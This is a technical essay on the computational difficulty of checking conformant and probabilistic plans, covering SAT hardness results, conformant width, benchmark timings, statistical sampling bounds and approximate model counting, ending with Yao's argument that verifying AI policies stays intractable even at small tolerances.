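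Work by Green and colleagues suggests that looking for a single measure may be a mistake. They took 189 families of formulas, each with a common origin, and had an AI coding agent write a separate solver for each family. The agent saw 80% of each family's formulas, and the researchers measured performance on the rest. Even counting the time to check the answers, the specialised solvers were on average five times faster than the best of four past competition winners, chosen separately for each family. Many of them reconstructed the original problem, such as placing rooks on a chessboard, and solved that instead of using standard SAT methods. A solver assembled from over a hundred of these specialised solvers won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, though not the main track overall.

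This is good evidence that real formulas contain structure and that general-purpose solvers leave a lot of it unused. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of plans, because the agent had examples from every family that the held-out formulas came from.

### Small formulas that defeat solvers

Solvers that handle some formulas with millions of variables fail on others with a few hundred. The best-known examples are random formulas in which every clause has three literals. Almost all of these are satisfiable when they have far fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost none are when they have far more. The hardest formulas lie near this threshold. Random formulas don't split into separate parts, so the clauses that a solver learns from them tend to be long and rule out little.

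These formulas can appear in a plan check. In the previous section's world model with the facts sat and fail, a plan could encode any formula using four steps, three notes and a close, for each three-literal clause. A random 600-variable formula near the threshold has about 2,560 clauses, so its plan has about 10,000 steps. It is one of the smaller plans that a clause-learning solver would probably fail to approve if it were conformant.

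Pigeonhole formulas are hard for a different reason. One such formula states that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with no two sharing a hole. It has 561 clauses and 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. People see at once that this is impossible, but a solver that uses only clause learning usually gets stuck at about a dozen holes, because it has to rule out the arrangements of interchangeable pigeons piecemeal. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proofs for these formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. A clause-learning run on an unsatisfiable formula produces a resolution proof, so the run can't be much shorter than the shortest proof.

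Haken's bound holds even if P equals NP. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved a similar result for random formulas: almost all those with a fixed number of clauses per variable above the threshold need exponentially long resolution proofs. These theorems apply only to resolution, while the coNP theorem applies to every possible checker but assumes that P and NP differ. The bounds on proof length are more concrete for someone using an ordinary clause-learning solver, because they apply to specific formulas on which it fails.

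One such bound covers a plan that is easy to check by other means. In the earlier example, sixty pumps share a switch. Each pump's action flips the switch if the pump works, and the switch must end where it started. Suppose a plan takes every pump's action once in numerical order and then once more in a shuffled order. A checker that counts each pump's actions approves this plan immediately.

The same check can be very hard when translated into SAT. Leroy Chew and colleagues proved in 2024 that a formula requiring the number of true variables to be both even and odd needs exponentially long resolution proofs, with high probability, if its two halves go through the variables in different, randomly chosen orders. The formula for the switch plan contains this one once we fix the switch halfway through the plan at its starting position. The first half then requires an even number of pumps to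 work, and the second half, together with the condition that the plan fails, requires an odd number. Fixing a variable never makes the shortest resolution proof longer, so the full formula needs a proof at least as long. For large numbers of pumps, a clause-learning solver would therefore run out of time on a plan that a few lines of code could approve.

Solvers can solve these particular formulas by using other kinds of reasoning. Green and colleagues note that Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method from linear algebra, solves even-or-odd constraints in polynomial time. One of their specialists handles the rook problem, a relative of the pigeonhole problem, by counting rows. Symmetry breaking helps with the pigeonhole problem by adding clauses that leave only one of many interchangeable arrangements, and the SAtRes post describes Satsuma, a tool for doing this. The winner of the 2026 main track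 was called satsuma-iter+kissat, so the technique is now part of a leading solver.

Each addition strengthens the proof system, so Haken's bound no longer applies. Nobody knows whether some stronger system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that such a system exists only if NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt. For some of the strongest systems, including DRAT, a proof format that solvers commonly use, nobody has yet proved that any family of formulas needs exponentially long proofs. So a reviewer can't point to a formula that will defeat every future solver, but has good reason to expect that hard formulas will remain.

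### "Non-adversarial" instances

In a 2009 survey of SAT solving, Sharad Malik and Lintao Zhang wrote that solvers exploit "the non-adversarial nature of practical instances". Both sides of the disagreement about plans can cite this remark as support.

The optimistic view is that ordinary work seldom produces formulas like those in the hardness proofs, so the solvers' record is a fair guide to how they will handle ordinary plans. The 2025 winner left 18% of the competition's formulas unsolved, but those formulas were chosen to be difficult, so this result doesn't greatly weaken the argument.

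According to the same remark, solvers succeed partly because of where their problem instances come from, so that success may not carry over to plans produced by a planner's search.

Problem instances can also be hard without anyone designing them to be. Chip designers often need to show that two differently designed multiplication circuits always give the same result, and SAT solvers have long struggled with this even for circuits of modest size. The problem is hard because multiplication mixes its inputs thoroughly, and a plan whose steps did the same could be just as hard to check.

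If a formula has small treewidth, a suitable solver is guaranteed to handle it quickly, whoever wrote the plan, and a reviewer can confirm an upper bound on the treewidth before relying on it. Community structure offers no such guarantee. It predicted solving times in a collection of industrial formulas, but Mull and colleagues' clustered random formulas score well on the same measure and are still hard. A reviewer who used community structure to decide which plans were easy to check would be relying on an association that might not hold for plans from a different source.

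## What makes benchmark plans easy to check?

Treewidth is a property of a single formula, so a reviewer has to measure it again for every plan, whereas Palacios and Geffner's conformant width depends only on the world model and can be computed before anyone submits a plan. A small width guarantees that a manageable number of simulations is enough to check any plan for that world model. Most of the standard problems for comparing conformant planners have a width of 1, which explains much of why their plans are easy to check.

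### How a few initial states can stand for all of them

Suppose a flooded cellar has m pumps. At least one works, and possibly several, but nobody knows which. The action run(i) drains the cellar if pump i works and otherwise does nothing. The goal is a dry cellar. Palacios and Geffner use an abstract version of this example, with facts x1 to xm and the starting condition "x1 or x2 or … or xm".

Any combination with at least one working pump is a possible initial state, so there are 2^m − 1 of them, more than a billion billion for 60 pumps. A checker needs to test only the m states in which exactly one pump works. A plan that works from all of those must run every pump at some point, since it couldn't drain the cellar when only pump 17 works, for example, without running pump 17. The plan will therefore run a working pump from any initial state. Extra working pumps can't make it fail, because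 no action in this world model does harm when a pump works. For 60 pumps, a checker can therefore run 60 short simulations instead of the 36 years of simulation that brute force would take.

Palacios and Geffner call a set of states a basis if any plan that works from every state in the set works from every possible initial state. A reviewer can tell when a small basis exists from the problem's conformant width, which is defined using three other ideas.

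Relevance describes which uncertain initial facts can affect which outcomes. One fact is relevant to another if it appears in the condition of an effect that changes the other, or if a chain of such effects links the two. Preconditions don't make facts relevant, because a plan may take an action only if its preconditions certainly hold, so uncertainty cannot spread through them. Palacios and Geffner also treat a fact and its negation separately. For example, "pump 17 works" is relevant to "the cellar is dry", but "pump 17 is broken" is not.

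A tag is an assumption about the start, such as "pump 17 works". A merge is a list of tags, at least one of which must be true at the start, so if the cellar is dry under every tag in a merge, it is certainly dry. Tags are the cases in the marking method that confirmed the pick-and-drop plan.

The width measures how complicated the cases have to be. Each goal and each precondition has a list of the starting conditions relevant to it. If a fact is relevant both when true and when false, the list also includes the condition "it is true or it is false". The width of a goal or precondition is the size of the smallest selection from its list such that every minimal way of satisfying the selected conditions also satisfies the rest of the list. The width of the world model is the largest of these widths. In the cellar, the list contains one condition, "at least one pump works". Selecting it gives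 m cases, one for each pump, so the width is 1 even though there are m unknown facts. In the formula-carrying world model, every unknown fact matters both when true and when false, so the selection has to include the true-or-false condition for each of the n facts, and the width is n.

Palacios and Geffner prove that if the width stays below a fixed bound as world models grow, the number of states in the smallest basis grows only polynomially. Computing the width takes time exponential in the width, so confirming that a width is small is fast. The theorem doesn't depend on where a plan came from, so a reviewer who has found a basis can use it to test every plan for that world model, including plans from a planner that is trying to get a bad plan approved.

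*Effective Heuristics and Belief Tracking for Planning with Incomplete Information* (Albore, Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) presents T1, a planner based on this result. T1 tracks a sample of initial states. If the problem's width is 0 or 1, the sample is certain to be a basis, so the plan needs no further verification. For wider problems, a SAT solver has to confirm that a plan that works for the sample also works for every other initial state.

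The guarantee has three limits. First, the starting conditions must be in a form that lets a program read off their consequences directly. Otherwise they could encode a logical formula that is hard to reason about, and even an empty plan would be hard to check. Most benchmarks are in this form or convert to it easily, and the conversion never took more than 48 seconds on the benchmarks that Palacios and Geffner's planner T0 solved. But in the larger instances of one competition domain, Rao's keys, over 300 starting conditions expanded to more than 5,000, and the program ran out of memory.

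Second, the theorem covers only deterministic actions. Palacios and Geffner handle chance by adding unknown facts that fix an action's outcome in advance, but each set of these facts works for only one use of the action. A plan that uses the action fifty times needs fifty sets, and all of them may be relevant to the same goal. The width can then grow with the plan, so a reviewer can't compute it beforehand.

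Third, testing a plan on a basis shows only whether the plan always works. If all combinations of working pumps are equally likely, the sixty basis states have a combined probability of about 5 in a hundred million billion. Unless the plan succeeds on all sixty, you can learn almost nothing about its success probability from its results on them.

### The widths of fifteen benchmarks

Palacios and Geffner worked out the width of fifteen benchmark domains, some of which are shown in the table. A domain is a family of problems that differ in size.

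| Domain | What is unknown | Unknown facts | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | which of n combinations opens a safe | n | 1 |
| Square-Center | the agent's position on an n × n grid | 2n | 1 |
| Logistics | where each of n packages is, among m places | n × m | 1 |
| Ring | the agent's room and the state of the windows in n rooms | 4n | 1 |
| Look-and-Grab, 1-dispose | where each of m objects lies on an n × n grid | n × n × m | m |
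| Sortnet | the values of n entries to be sorted | n | n |
| Adder | n pairs of bits to be added | 2n | 2n |
| Blocks | the arrangement of n blocks | n(n−1) + 3n + 1 | same |

Six more domains have width 1, which makes ten in all. Logistics shows why width 1 is common. There may be hundreds of unknown facts, but the goal for each package depends only on where that package started, so a checker can handle the packages one at a time.

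Sortnet, Adder and Blocks have the largest widths possible, because every unknown fact can influence every other through the conditions of the actions. The other two domains, Look-and-Grab and 1-dispose, fall in between. In 1-dispose, a robot collects objects from a grid and throws them away, and it can pick up an object only if its hand is empty. Whether it picks up the second object therefore depends on whether it is already holding the first. This links the unknown positions of all the objects, just as the latch connected the sixty pumps. A related domain, Dispose, lacks this condition and has width 1. T0 solved Dispose with two objects on an 8 × 8 grid in 18 seconds, but ran out of memory on the matching 1-dispose problem.

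The work of checking a plan rises steeply with width. In 1-dispose on an 8 × 8 grid, each object can start in 64 places, so reasoning by cases about three objects takes up to 64^3, or about 260,000, cases. Six objects take up to about 69 billion. Parameterised complexity, a branch of complexity theory that measures work by some feature of the problem as well as by its size, separates two kinds of growth. With brute force on a fixed number of unknown facts, the work grows only in proportion to the plan's length. In 1-dispose, the number of cases grows like the number of grid squares to the power of the width. Both kinds of growth are polynomial if the feature is fixed, but the second quickly becomes impractical for widths above three or four.

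In 2015, Ronald de Haan, Martin Kronegger and Andreas Pfandler applied this kind of analysis to finding plans. The problem of finding a conformant plan of reasonable length probably can't be expressed as a SAT formula of reasonable size, so they studied which features, if small, would make an efficient translation possible. The number of unknown facts is an obvious candidate. With ten unknown facts, the formula can contain 1,024 copies of the simulation, one for each initial state and all using the same plan, while a formula for checking a given plan needs only one copy.

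### Most of the published run times measure search

Palacios and Geffner also report how long planners took on these domains. T0 uses tags and merges to translate a conformant problem into a classical one, which it passes to a classical planner. It solved bomb-100-100, a width-1 problem in which any of 100 packages may contain a bomb, in 9.4 seconds, but ran out of memory on sortnet-10. KACMBP, which stores sets of states as compact decision diagrams, solved sortnet-10 in 0.1 seconds, so width does not seem to predict difficulty for every planner.

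These times include both finding a plan and checking it, and most of the difficulty is in finding it. Sortnet-10 has only about 2,000 initial states, and KACMBP's plan has 55 steps. A checker could simulate that plan from every initial state in about 110,000 action steps, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The gap is even wider for the smallest Adder problem, which has 18 initial states. T0 found no plan in two hours, and POND, the only planner that succeeded, took 26 minutes to find a five-step plan that anyone could check by hand. So run times on high-width benchmarks are a poor measure of how hard the plans are to review.

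How people write the world model also matters. In the usual version of Sortnet, the facts record whether each entry is high or low. Palacios and Geffner rewrote it with facts that compare two entries, such as "entry 3 is less than entry 5". The new version still has the largest possible width. But after an action puts two entries in order, a checker can mark the comparison between them as definitely true, whereas in the usual version both entries remain unknown. With the new version, the simplest translation, which tracks only whether each fact is true, false or unknown, was enough to find plans for up to 20 entries. Conformant-FF and POND could not get beyond three. The translation can't confirm every correct way of sorting, but a planner only needs to find one that it can confirm.

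A small change to the cellar shows that a high width doesn't even imply a large basis. Suppose each pump also has an action that runs it in reverse, which floods the cellar again if the pump works. Each pump now matters both when it works and when it doesn't, and the width rises from 1 to m. Yet the same m initial states are still enough to check a plan. If a plan succeeds when only pump 17 works, its last action on pump 17 must be a draining one. If the same is true of every pump, the last action to have any effect drains the cellar, whatever the initial state. A low width therefore guarantees easy checking, but a high-width world model may still have a shortcut that nobody has found.

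Checking a Sortnet plan, however, has no known shortcut. It means deciding whether a given sequence of compare-and-swap steps sorts every possible input. This problem is coNP-complete, and Ian Parberry showed in 1991 that it remains so even for sorting networks that are nearly as shallow as possible. For a given number of entries, all plans share one simple world model, so the difficulty lies in the plan, as it does in the formula-carrying construction, but here nobody designed the world model to make checking hard. The benchmark plans are easy to check only because the instances are small. For 11 entries there are 2,048 cases to test, and for 60 there would be over a billion billion.

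### How long the check itself takes

A few researchers have measured checking separately. Grastien and Scala (2018), in *Sampling Strategies for Conformant Planning*, study CPCES, a planner that uses the same loop of candidates and counterexamples as a QBF solver. A classical planner proposes a plan that works from a small sample of initial states, and when a solver finds a counterexample, CPCES adds it to the sample.

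One of their examples has an agent somewhere on a 5 × 5 grid that must reach the centre without knowing where it started. It can move in four directions and stays put if it hits a wall. Number the columns and rows from 0 to 4, so that the centre is (2, 2). CPCES might proceed like this:

- The empty plan fails from the corner (0, 0).
- "East, east, north, north" works from (0, 0) but fails from (1, 0).
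- "West, east, east, north, north" works from both but fails from the opposite corner, (4, 4).
- "Four east, two west, four north, two south" works from all three, and the solver finds no counterexample.

The last plan works because the walls remove the uncertainty. After four moves east, the agent must be in the last column. For this grid, two opposite corners form a basis. An agent that starts further west never overtakes one that starts further east, so if the agents from both corners end up in the middle column, those that start between them do too. The same argument applies to the rows. A reviewer could test any plan for this problem by tracing it from two squares instead of 25.

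Grastien and Scala report the total time each program took. The following figures are for the version of CPCES that keeps every counterexample it finds.

| Problem | Plans checked | Finding plans | Checking plans | Average check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-dispose (P4.2) | 76 | 2,094 s | 9.2 s | 0.12 s |
| Look-and-Grab (P8 3 3) | 11 | 6.3 s | 1.3 s | 0.12 s |
| Dispose (P4.3) | 41 | 2.0 s | 3.2 s | 0.08 s |
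| Bomb (P20-10) | 32 | 0.65 s | 0.67 s | 0.02 s |

The averages are the checking time divided by the number of plans. A check took about a tenth of a second or less in all four problems, even in 1-dispose, where finding the plans took more than half an hour. Consistent with this imbalance, the later paper *Improvements to CPCES* (Zhang and Grastien, 2023) describes three ways to speed up CPCES, all of which reduce the work of finding candidate plans.

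Grastien and Scala also built a grid with a swamp that the agent can never leave. The swamp lies next to a wall, so whether the agent falls in depends on both its row and its column, which raises the width to 2. T1 failed on every such grid with more than 36 squares. CPCES solved the largest grid, 400 squares, in about 25 minutes after checking 185 candidate plans.

In *CPCES* (2020), Grastien and Scala suggest reading the sample that remains at the end of a run as a justification for the plan, because each state in it ruled out a simpler candidate plan. If the sample is small, a reviewer could trace the plan from each state by hand. But the sample need not be a basis, so a reviewer can't use it to approve a different plan. Another plan might work from every state in the sample and still fail from a state that CPCES never had to add.

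The largest set of measurements comes from Fang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*. Their planner starts with a plan for one initial state and repairs it whenever a solver finds a counterexample. It solved 989 of 1,179 problems from 50 domains, with a limit of one hour per problem. On a variant of Dispose with very many initial states, it checked about 119 plans per problem, taking about 14 milliseconds each. A version of CPCES took about a second per check in the same domain. The new planner checks faster mainly because it simplifies the formula before solving it and removes redundant steps from the plan.

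The number of initial states hardly mattered. One problem in the Coins domain has 10^16 initial states, but the planner considered only 84 of them and produced a conformant plan of 1,009 steps in 24 seconds.

Checking can take most of the time, though. In the Reward domain, where plans averaged almost 800 steps, checking took 304 of the 330 seconds that Fang and colleagues measured per problem. The planner may have made many checks in that time, so we can't conclude that any one of them was slow.

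The way a planner uses its solver can also make easy checks slow. Conformant-FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Ronen Brafman published in 2006, calls a SAT solver throughout its search to find out which facts are certain after each sequence of actions. Palacios and Geffner found that it evaluated 156 sequences a second on one Bomb problem but took about 17 seconds per sequence on a Safe problem with 100 combinations. The Safe problem has only 100 initial states, so simulating a sequence from all of them would have been almost instant. The times include the calculations that guide the search, but they still show that a planner's speed can be a poor guide to how difficult the check is.

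### Plans that must follow a procedure

Some reviewers care how a plan reaches its goal as well as whether it does. A hospital, for example, may require every step to belong to an approved procedure. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning can express such rules through methods that break large tasks into smaller ones until only basic actions are left. To verify a plan, a checker must decide whether the methods can produce its exact sequence of actions. Gregor Behnke, Daniel Höller and Susanne Biundo proved in 2015 that this is NP-complete, even though the starting situation is fully known.

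The difficulty comes from working out which step belongs to which task. Suppose two technicians work at the same time, one with the checklist "open, test, close" and the other with "open, close, test". Their combined log reads "open, open, close, test, test, close". The first "close" must belong to the second technician, because the first may not close anything before testing. The remaining steps then fit, so the log is legitimate. For two checklists, a program can track every possible pair of positions, but the number of combinations of positions grows exponentially with the number of checklists. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) proves that verification is NP-hard even if the tasks consist entirely of independent chains like these.

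This kind of hardness is much less of a problem for a reviewer than the coNP-hardness of conformant plans, because a valid plan has a short proof that records which step belongs to which task. A planner that builds its plan by breaking down tasks already has this record. If it submits the record with the plan, the reviewer can confirm in polynomial time that the plan follows the rules.

Verification is also easy when the rules fix the order of all the steps, because it then resembles parsing a sentence with a grammar, which takes polynomial time. Verification would be harder for a hospital that lets procedures overlap freely, unless its staff recorded which procedure each step belonged to.

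### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

People who were building planners wrote most of these benchmarks. Of the 50 domains that Fang and colleagues collected, 13 came from planning competitions and 34 from papers that introduced a planner, including one domain of their own. At least seven of the 50 are versions of Dispose, so the collection is also less varied than 50 distinct domains would be.

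Researchers have good reasons to publish a domain on which other planners fail, as Grastien and Scala did with their swamps and Palacios and Geffner did with 1-dispose. They have less reason to publish one on which their own planner also fails, and this limits how hard the problems in the collection are. Adder is an exception. Fang and colleagues' planner could not read its files, and only two of the nine planners they compared solved any problems in the competition's 2006 or 2008 version.

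The checking times have a further bias, because they come only from problems that the planners solved. If a check never finishes, the results list the problem as unsolved, just like problems for which the planner never found a candidate. For the domains in which their planner solved nothing, Fang and colleagues blame the search or the program that reads the input files. That suggests that checks rarely caused the failures there, but they could still have caused failures in domains where the planner solved only some of the problems.

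Even a complete record would describe only the plans that these planners happen to produce. CPCES uses a classical planner to find any plan that works from a few initial states, without favouring plans that are hard to check. The choice of planner can greatly affect how hard a plan is to review. On sortnet-10, KACMBP's plan has 55 steps, as many as a simple bubble sort of 11 entries needs, while another planner, MBP, found a plan with 37. A reviewer could use the regular pattern of a bubble sort to prove it correct for any number of entries, but a shorter plan may have no such pattern.

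Palacios and Geffner note that few practical problems are purely conformant, so practical experience with conformant plans is limited. The closest evidence comes from similar checks in other fields. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets customers write access policies that state who may do what with their data. Its checker, Zelkova, uses a solver to look for a request that a policy allows but should not. As in a plan check, a satisfying assignment is a counterexample. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the checker's use had grown from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion in five years.

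In principle, these policies could be as hard to check as any SAT formula. A policy can contain a list of statements that each deny requests meeting several conditions at once, and finding a request that none of them denies amounts to solving a SAT problem. But customers write policies to control access and have no reason to encode hard SAT problems in them. Amazon also limits policy length. A policy attached to a storage bucket can be at most 20 kilobytes, which leaves room for only a hundred or so such statements, and a modern solver would easily handle a formula of that size.

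## Is an approximate check enough?

Reviewers approve many plans that sometimes fail, so they often need to know how likely a plan is to succeed. Comparing that probability exactly with a threshold is PP-complete, but this result depends heavily on the comparison being exact. In the reduction by Littman and colleagues, one extra satisfying assignment of the encoded formula can move the plan across the threshold. With 60 variables, that changes the success probability by about one part in a billion billion. No reviewer would care about a difference that small, and the problem is much easier if the reviewer accepts a margin of error.

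### How many runs an estimate takes

To estimate a plan's success probability, you can draw an initial state at random according to its probability, simulate the plan, draw the outcome of each chance effect as it comes up, and note whether the goal holds at the end. After N independent runs, the estimate q is the share of runs that succeeded. Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality limits how often q can be far from the true probability p:

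P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2Nε²)

If δ is the acceptable chance of an error larger than ε, N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough. For an estimate within 0.01 at 99.9% confidence, this is ln(2,000) / 0.0002, or about 38,000 runs.

The number of unknown facts doesn't appear in the formula, because each run contributes only a yes or a no. A plan with 1,000 unknown facts needs no more runs than a plan with ten, although each run may take longer. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% also takes relatively few extra runs, about 73,000 in total for the same margin. But a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many runs.

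Suppose a reviewer requires a success probability of 95% and approves any plan that scores at least 96% in 38,000 runs. A plan below 95% has at most one chance in a thousand of passing, and a plan above 97% has at most the same chance of being rejected. For plans in between, the outcome depends partly on luck. The plans that make the exact problem hard all fall in this band, because their success probabilities are extremely close to the threshold.

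### Where sampling runs out

A margin of 0.01 is too coarse if the acceptable failure rate is one in a million. It is better to require many runs with no failures. A plan with failure rate f has no failures in N runs with probability (1 − f)^N, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/N. So if N runs produce no failures, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N.

| What the reviewer wants to establish | Runs | At 1 millisecond per run | At 1 second per run |
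|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability within 0.01 (99.9% confidence) | 38,000 | 38 seconds | 11 hours |
| Success probability within 0.001 (99.9%) | 3.8 million | 63 minutes | 44 days |
| Failure rate below one in a million (95%) | 3 million | 50 minutes | 35 days |
| Failure rate below one in a billion (95%) | 3 billion | 35 days | 95 years |

The number of runs in the last row is practical if the simulator is fast or the reviewer can spread the runs over many computers. It is impractical if each run is a detailed physical simulation, and even more so if it is a real-world trial.

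Sampling is good at finding failures that depend on a few facts. If each unknown fact is independently true with probability 1/2, a million runs have a 98% chance of finding a failure that needs particular values of 18 facts. If the failure needs particular values of 40 facts, the chance is about 0.00009%. In a plan with 40 unknown facts, such a failure occurs in only one of 2^40, or about a trillion, possible initial states.

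If the plan has to work every time, sampling gave the wrong answer. But if the initial states really are equally likely and the reviewer can accept about one failure in a trillion attempts, approving the plan was reasonable. A SAT solver would find this failure much more easily, because the condition "these 40 facts have these values" fixes all 40 values, so the solver doesn't have to guess any of them.

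### Counting failures with a SAT solver

SAT solvers can also estimate how many initial states lead to failure, even when those states are a tiny share of the total. The idea goes back to Larry Stockmeyer, who showed in 1983 that a program with access to a solver for NP problems could estimate such a count in polynomial time.

Suppose a plan has 60 unknown facts, each true with probability 1/2, and fails from about a million (2^20) of the 2^60 initial states. Its failure rate is about one in a trillion, so confirming this by plain sampling would take trillions of runs. A solver can find one failing state directly, and the program then estimates how many there are by adding random parity constraints. For each constraint, the program includes each fact with probability 1/2 and randomly requires either an odd or an even number of the included facts to be true. Each failing state meets a constraint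 with probability 1/2, so each constraint removes about half of those that remain. After 20 constraints, about one should be left, and the solver should find none soon afterwards. If the failing states run out after about 20 constraints, the program estimates that there were about 2^20 at the start.

Fichte and Hecher's formula (a or b) and (c or d), which has nine satisfying assignments, is small enough to try by hand:

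| Constraints so far | Assignments left | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one of a and c is true | 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| also, exactly one of b and d is true | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| also, a is true | 1 | 1 × 8 = 8 |

A less lucky first constraint, such as "exactly one of a and b is true", leaves six assignments and gives an estimate of 12. Programs therefore repeat the procedure with new constraints and take the median. According to *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026), in a single round with 20 constraints, a formula with at least 2^25 satisfying assignments remains satisfiable with probability at least 97%, and one with at most 2^15 becomes unsatisfiable with at least the same probability.

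Sampling gives an absolute margin, such as 0.01, whereas this method gives a relative one, such as a factor of two, however rare the failures are. It handles unequal probabilities by replacing facts with fair coin flips. A fact that is true with probability 3/8 becomes three flips, and three of their eight outcomes make it true. If an action has several possible outcomes without known probabilities, one initial state can produce several satisfying assignments. Projected counting, which Fichte and Hecher define, counts that state only once.

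*A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), by Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi, introduced the practical version, ApproxMC. It adds constraints until few enough assignments are left to list, then scales up their count. According to *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), a later version reduced the number of solver calls from linear to logarithmic in the number of variables. *Approximate Model Counting* (2023) proves that no method can do better than logarithmic growth.

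In complexity theory, approximate counting is much easier than exact counting. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that a single call to an exact counter is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, whereas an estimate takes only a modest number of SAT calls. But those calls can be hard. The program must first check whether the plan has any counterexample, which is the coNP-complete problem, so a plan that contains a random 600-variable formula would be too hard for an approximate counter as well. The parity constraints add to the difficulty because clause learning alone works poorly on them. Soos and Meel published a solver in 2019 that handles clauses and parity constraints together.

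In *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting*, Pote, Meel and Yang (2025) tested ApproxMC7, a version of the method for rough estimates. It checks only whether any assignment is left, not how many. On a formula with about 13,000 variables, this reduced the number of solver calls from 336 to 17. With 100 seconds per formula, ApproxMC7 solved 1,072 of 2,247 formulas, and the previous version solved 801. ApproxMC7 guaranteed only that an estimate would be within a factor of 14 of the true count, with 80% confidence. Of the 698 estimates that the researchers could compare with an exact count, 40 were outside that range, and the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 2.6.

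An estimate within a factor of 14 can still be good enough for a reviewer. If the limit is one failure in a billion and the estimate is one in a trillion, the true rate is almost certainly acceptable. ApproxMC7's formula gives 80% confidence after one round and 99.9% after eleven. Its guarantee doesn't hold for a tolerance of a factor of two or less (*Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, 2025), so a reviewer needs the slower versions for more precise estimates.

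The number of variables is a poor guide to which formulas these programs can handle. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) ran the core routine nine times on each of a set of test formulas, with a 30-second limit. On a formula with 100 variables and about 2^50 satisfying assignments, no run finished. On another with 100 variables but about 2^100 satisfying assignments, the average run took under half a second.

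Approximate counters don't always beat exact ones, either. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) used both to analyse classifiers made of many decision trees. ApproxMC solved 579 of 3,194 instances, the exact counter Ganak solved 721, and a program written for this task solved 1,552. Progress has been faster on formulas about fixed-width integers, which a world model needs if it includes quantities. *CSB* (2026) counted 640 of 661 instances in approximate mode, compared with 111 for the previous leading program.

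### Steering the simulation towards failure

When a formula is too hard for a SAT solver, or nobody can translate the simulator into a formula, the reviewer can still use importance sampling, which makes rare failures more common in the sample. Suppose a plan fails only if six particular parts are all broken, and each is broken independently with probability 1/100. The failure rate is one in a trillion. The reviewer can simulate a world in which each of those parts is broken half the time, so that one run in 64 fails. To correct for the change, the reviewer multiplies each failure by (0.01/0.5)^6, or 6.4 × 10^-11, before averaging over all the runs. With 38,000 runs, there will be about 600 failures, and the estimate will usually be within 8% of the true failure rate.

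Its weakness is that the reviewer has to know roughly where the failures are. Suppose the same plan also fails whenever an unrelated seventh part is broken, which happens one time in a million. The 38,000 runs would probably include no such case, and the reviewer would report a failure rate of one in a trillion, with a small error bar, when the true rate was a million times higher.

Another method, splitting, requires less knowledge of the cause. The reviewer defines stages on the way to failure, such as a tank being 60%, 80% and 100% full, and starts many new runs from the states that reached each stage. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, 12 stages are enough to measure a rate of one in a trillion, with perhaps a few thousand runs at each stage. But splitting works only if some runs come closer to failure than others. When a plan fails for exactly one combination of 40 switches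 and works normally for every other, the reviewer has no stages to use.

### Planners that accept some risk

A conformant probabilistic planner looks for a fixed sequence of actions that succeeds with at least a given probability θ. *A Relevance-Based Compilation Method for Conformant Probabilistic Planning* (Taig and Brafman, 2014) describes how several planners check candidate plans. One of them, Probabilistic-FF (Domshlak and Hoffmann, 2007), represents the uncertainty as a network of variables that depend on one another, and the network grows with every step of the plan. The planner uses weighted model counting to decide whether a plan's probability of success is at least θ, and approximations only to guide its search.

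Taig and Brafman's planners avoid computing the probability of success during the search. They rely on the fact that a plan succeeds with probability at least θ exactly when it works from every state in some set of initial states whose total probability is at least θ. Their earlier planner, PCBP, adds an action for each initial state that lets the plan ignore that state, at a cost equal to the state's probability. A plan is a solution if the total cost of these actions is at most 1 − θ. The later planner, RBPP, first chooses which states to ignore, then gives the rest to an ordinary conformant planner.

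In one test problem, a safe has 70 possible combinations, and a plan must open it with probability at least θ. For θ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, RBPP's plans tried 18, 35 and 53 combinations, the fewest possible if all combinations are equally likely. At 0.75, RBPP took 0.07 seconds with T0 as its conformant planner, while Probabilistic-FF took 9.6 seconds. On one large logistics problem, RBPP with Conformant-FF took between 15 and 33 seconds, while Probabilistic-FF and PCBP had not finished after 30 minutes.

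A reviewer could use the same fact to make checking easier. The planner would submit its plan with a simple description of the initial states it is meant to handle, and the reviewer would check that those states have enough total probability and that the plan works from all of them. For example, if sixty pumps each work with probability 0.999, the set "pumps 1 to 10 work" has probability 0.99, and what remains is a conformant check with 50 unknown facts. This replaces a PP-complete problem with a coNP-complete one, as long as the probability of the set is easy to compute. However, the check gives only a lower bound on the plan's probability of success, and if a plan works from a large but irregular set of states, that set may have no simple description.

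The bound also leaves out what happens in the ignored states. Probabilistic-FF requires every action's preconditions to hold in all initial states, even those from which the plan misses the goal. Taig and Brafman drop this requirement, though they accept that it may make sense where taking an action whose preconditions don't hold could be catastrophic. A reviewer who cares about how a plan fails would want to keep the requirement.

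### Yao's argument about small tolerances

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that accepting a small error rate doesn't help. It treats AI systems as policies that map inputs to safe or unsafe outputs, so an input plays the role of an initial state. It claims that verifying a policy remains coNP-complete for nonzero tolerances, and that the tolerance needed in aviation or medicine, such as one in a billion, "falls squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system.

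Like the hardness proofs for plans, the proof encodes a logical formula, here as a policy that is unsafe on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. If the formula has m variables and is not always true, at least one of the 2^m inputs is unsafe, so the error rate is at least 2^-m. With a tolerance below 2^-m, the policy is therefore acceptable only if the formula is always true, and checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

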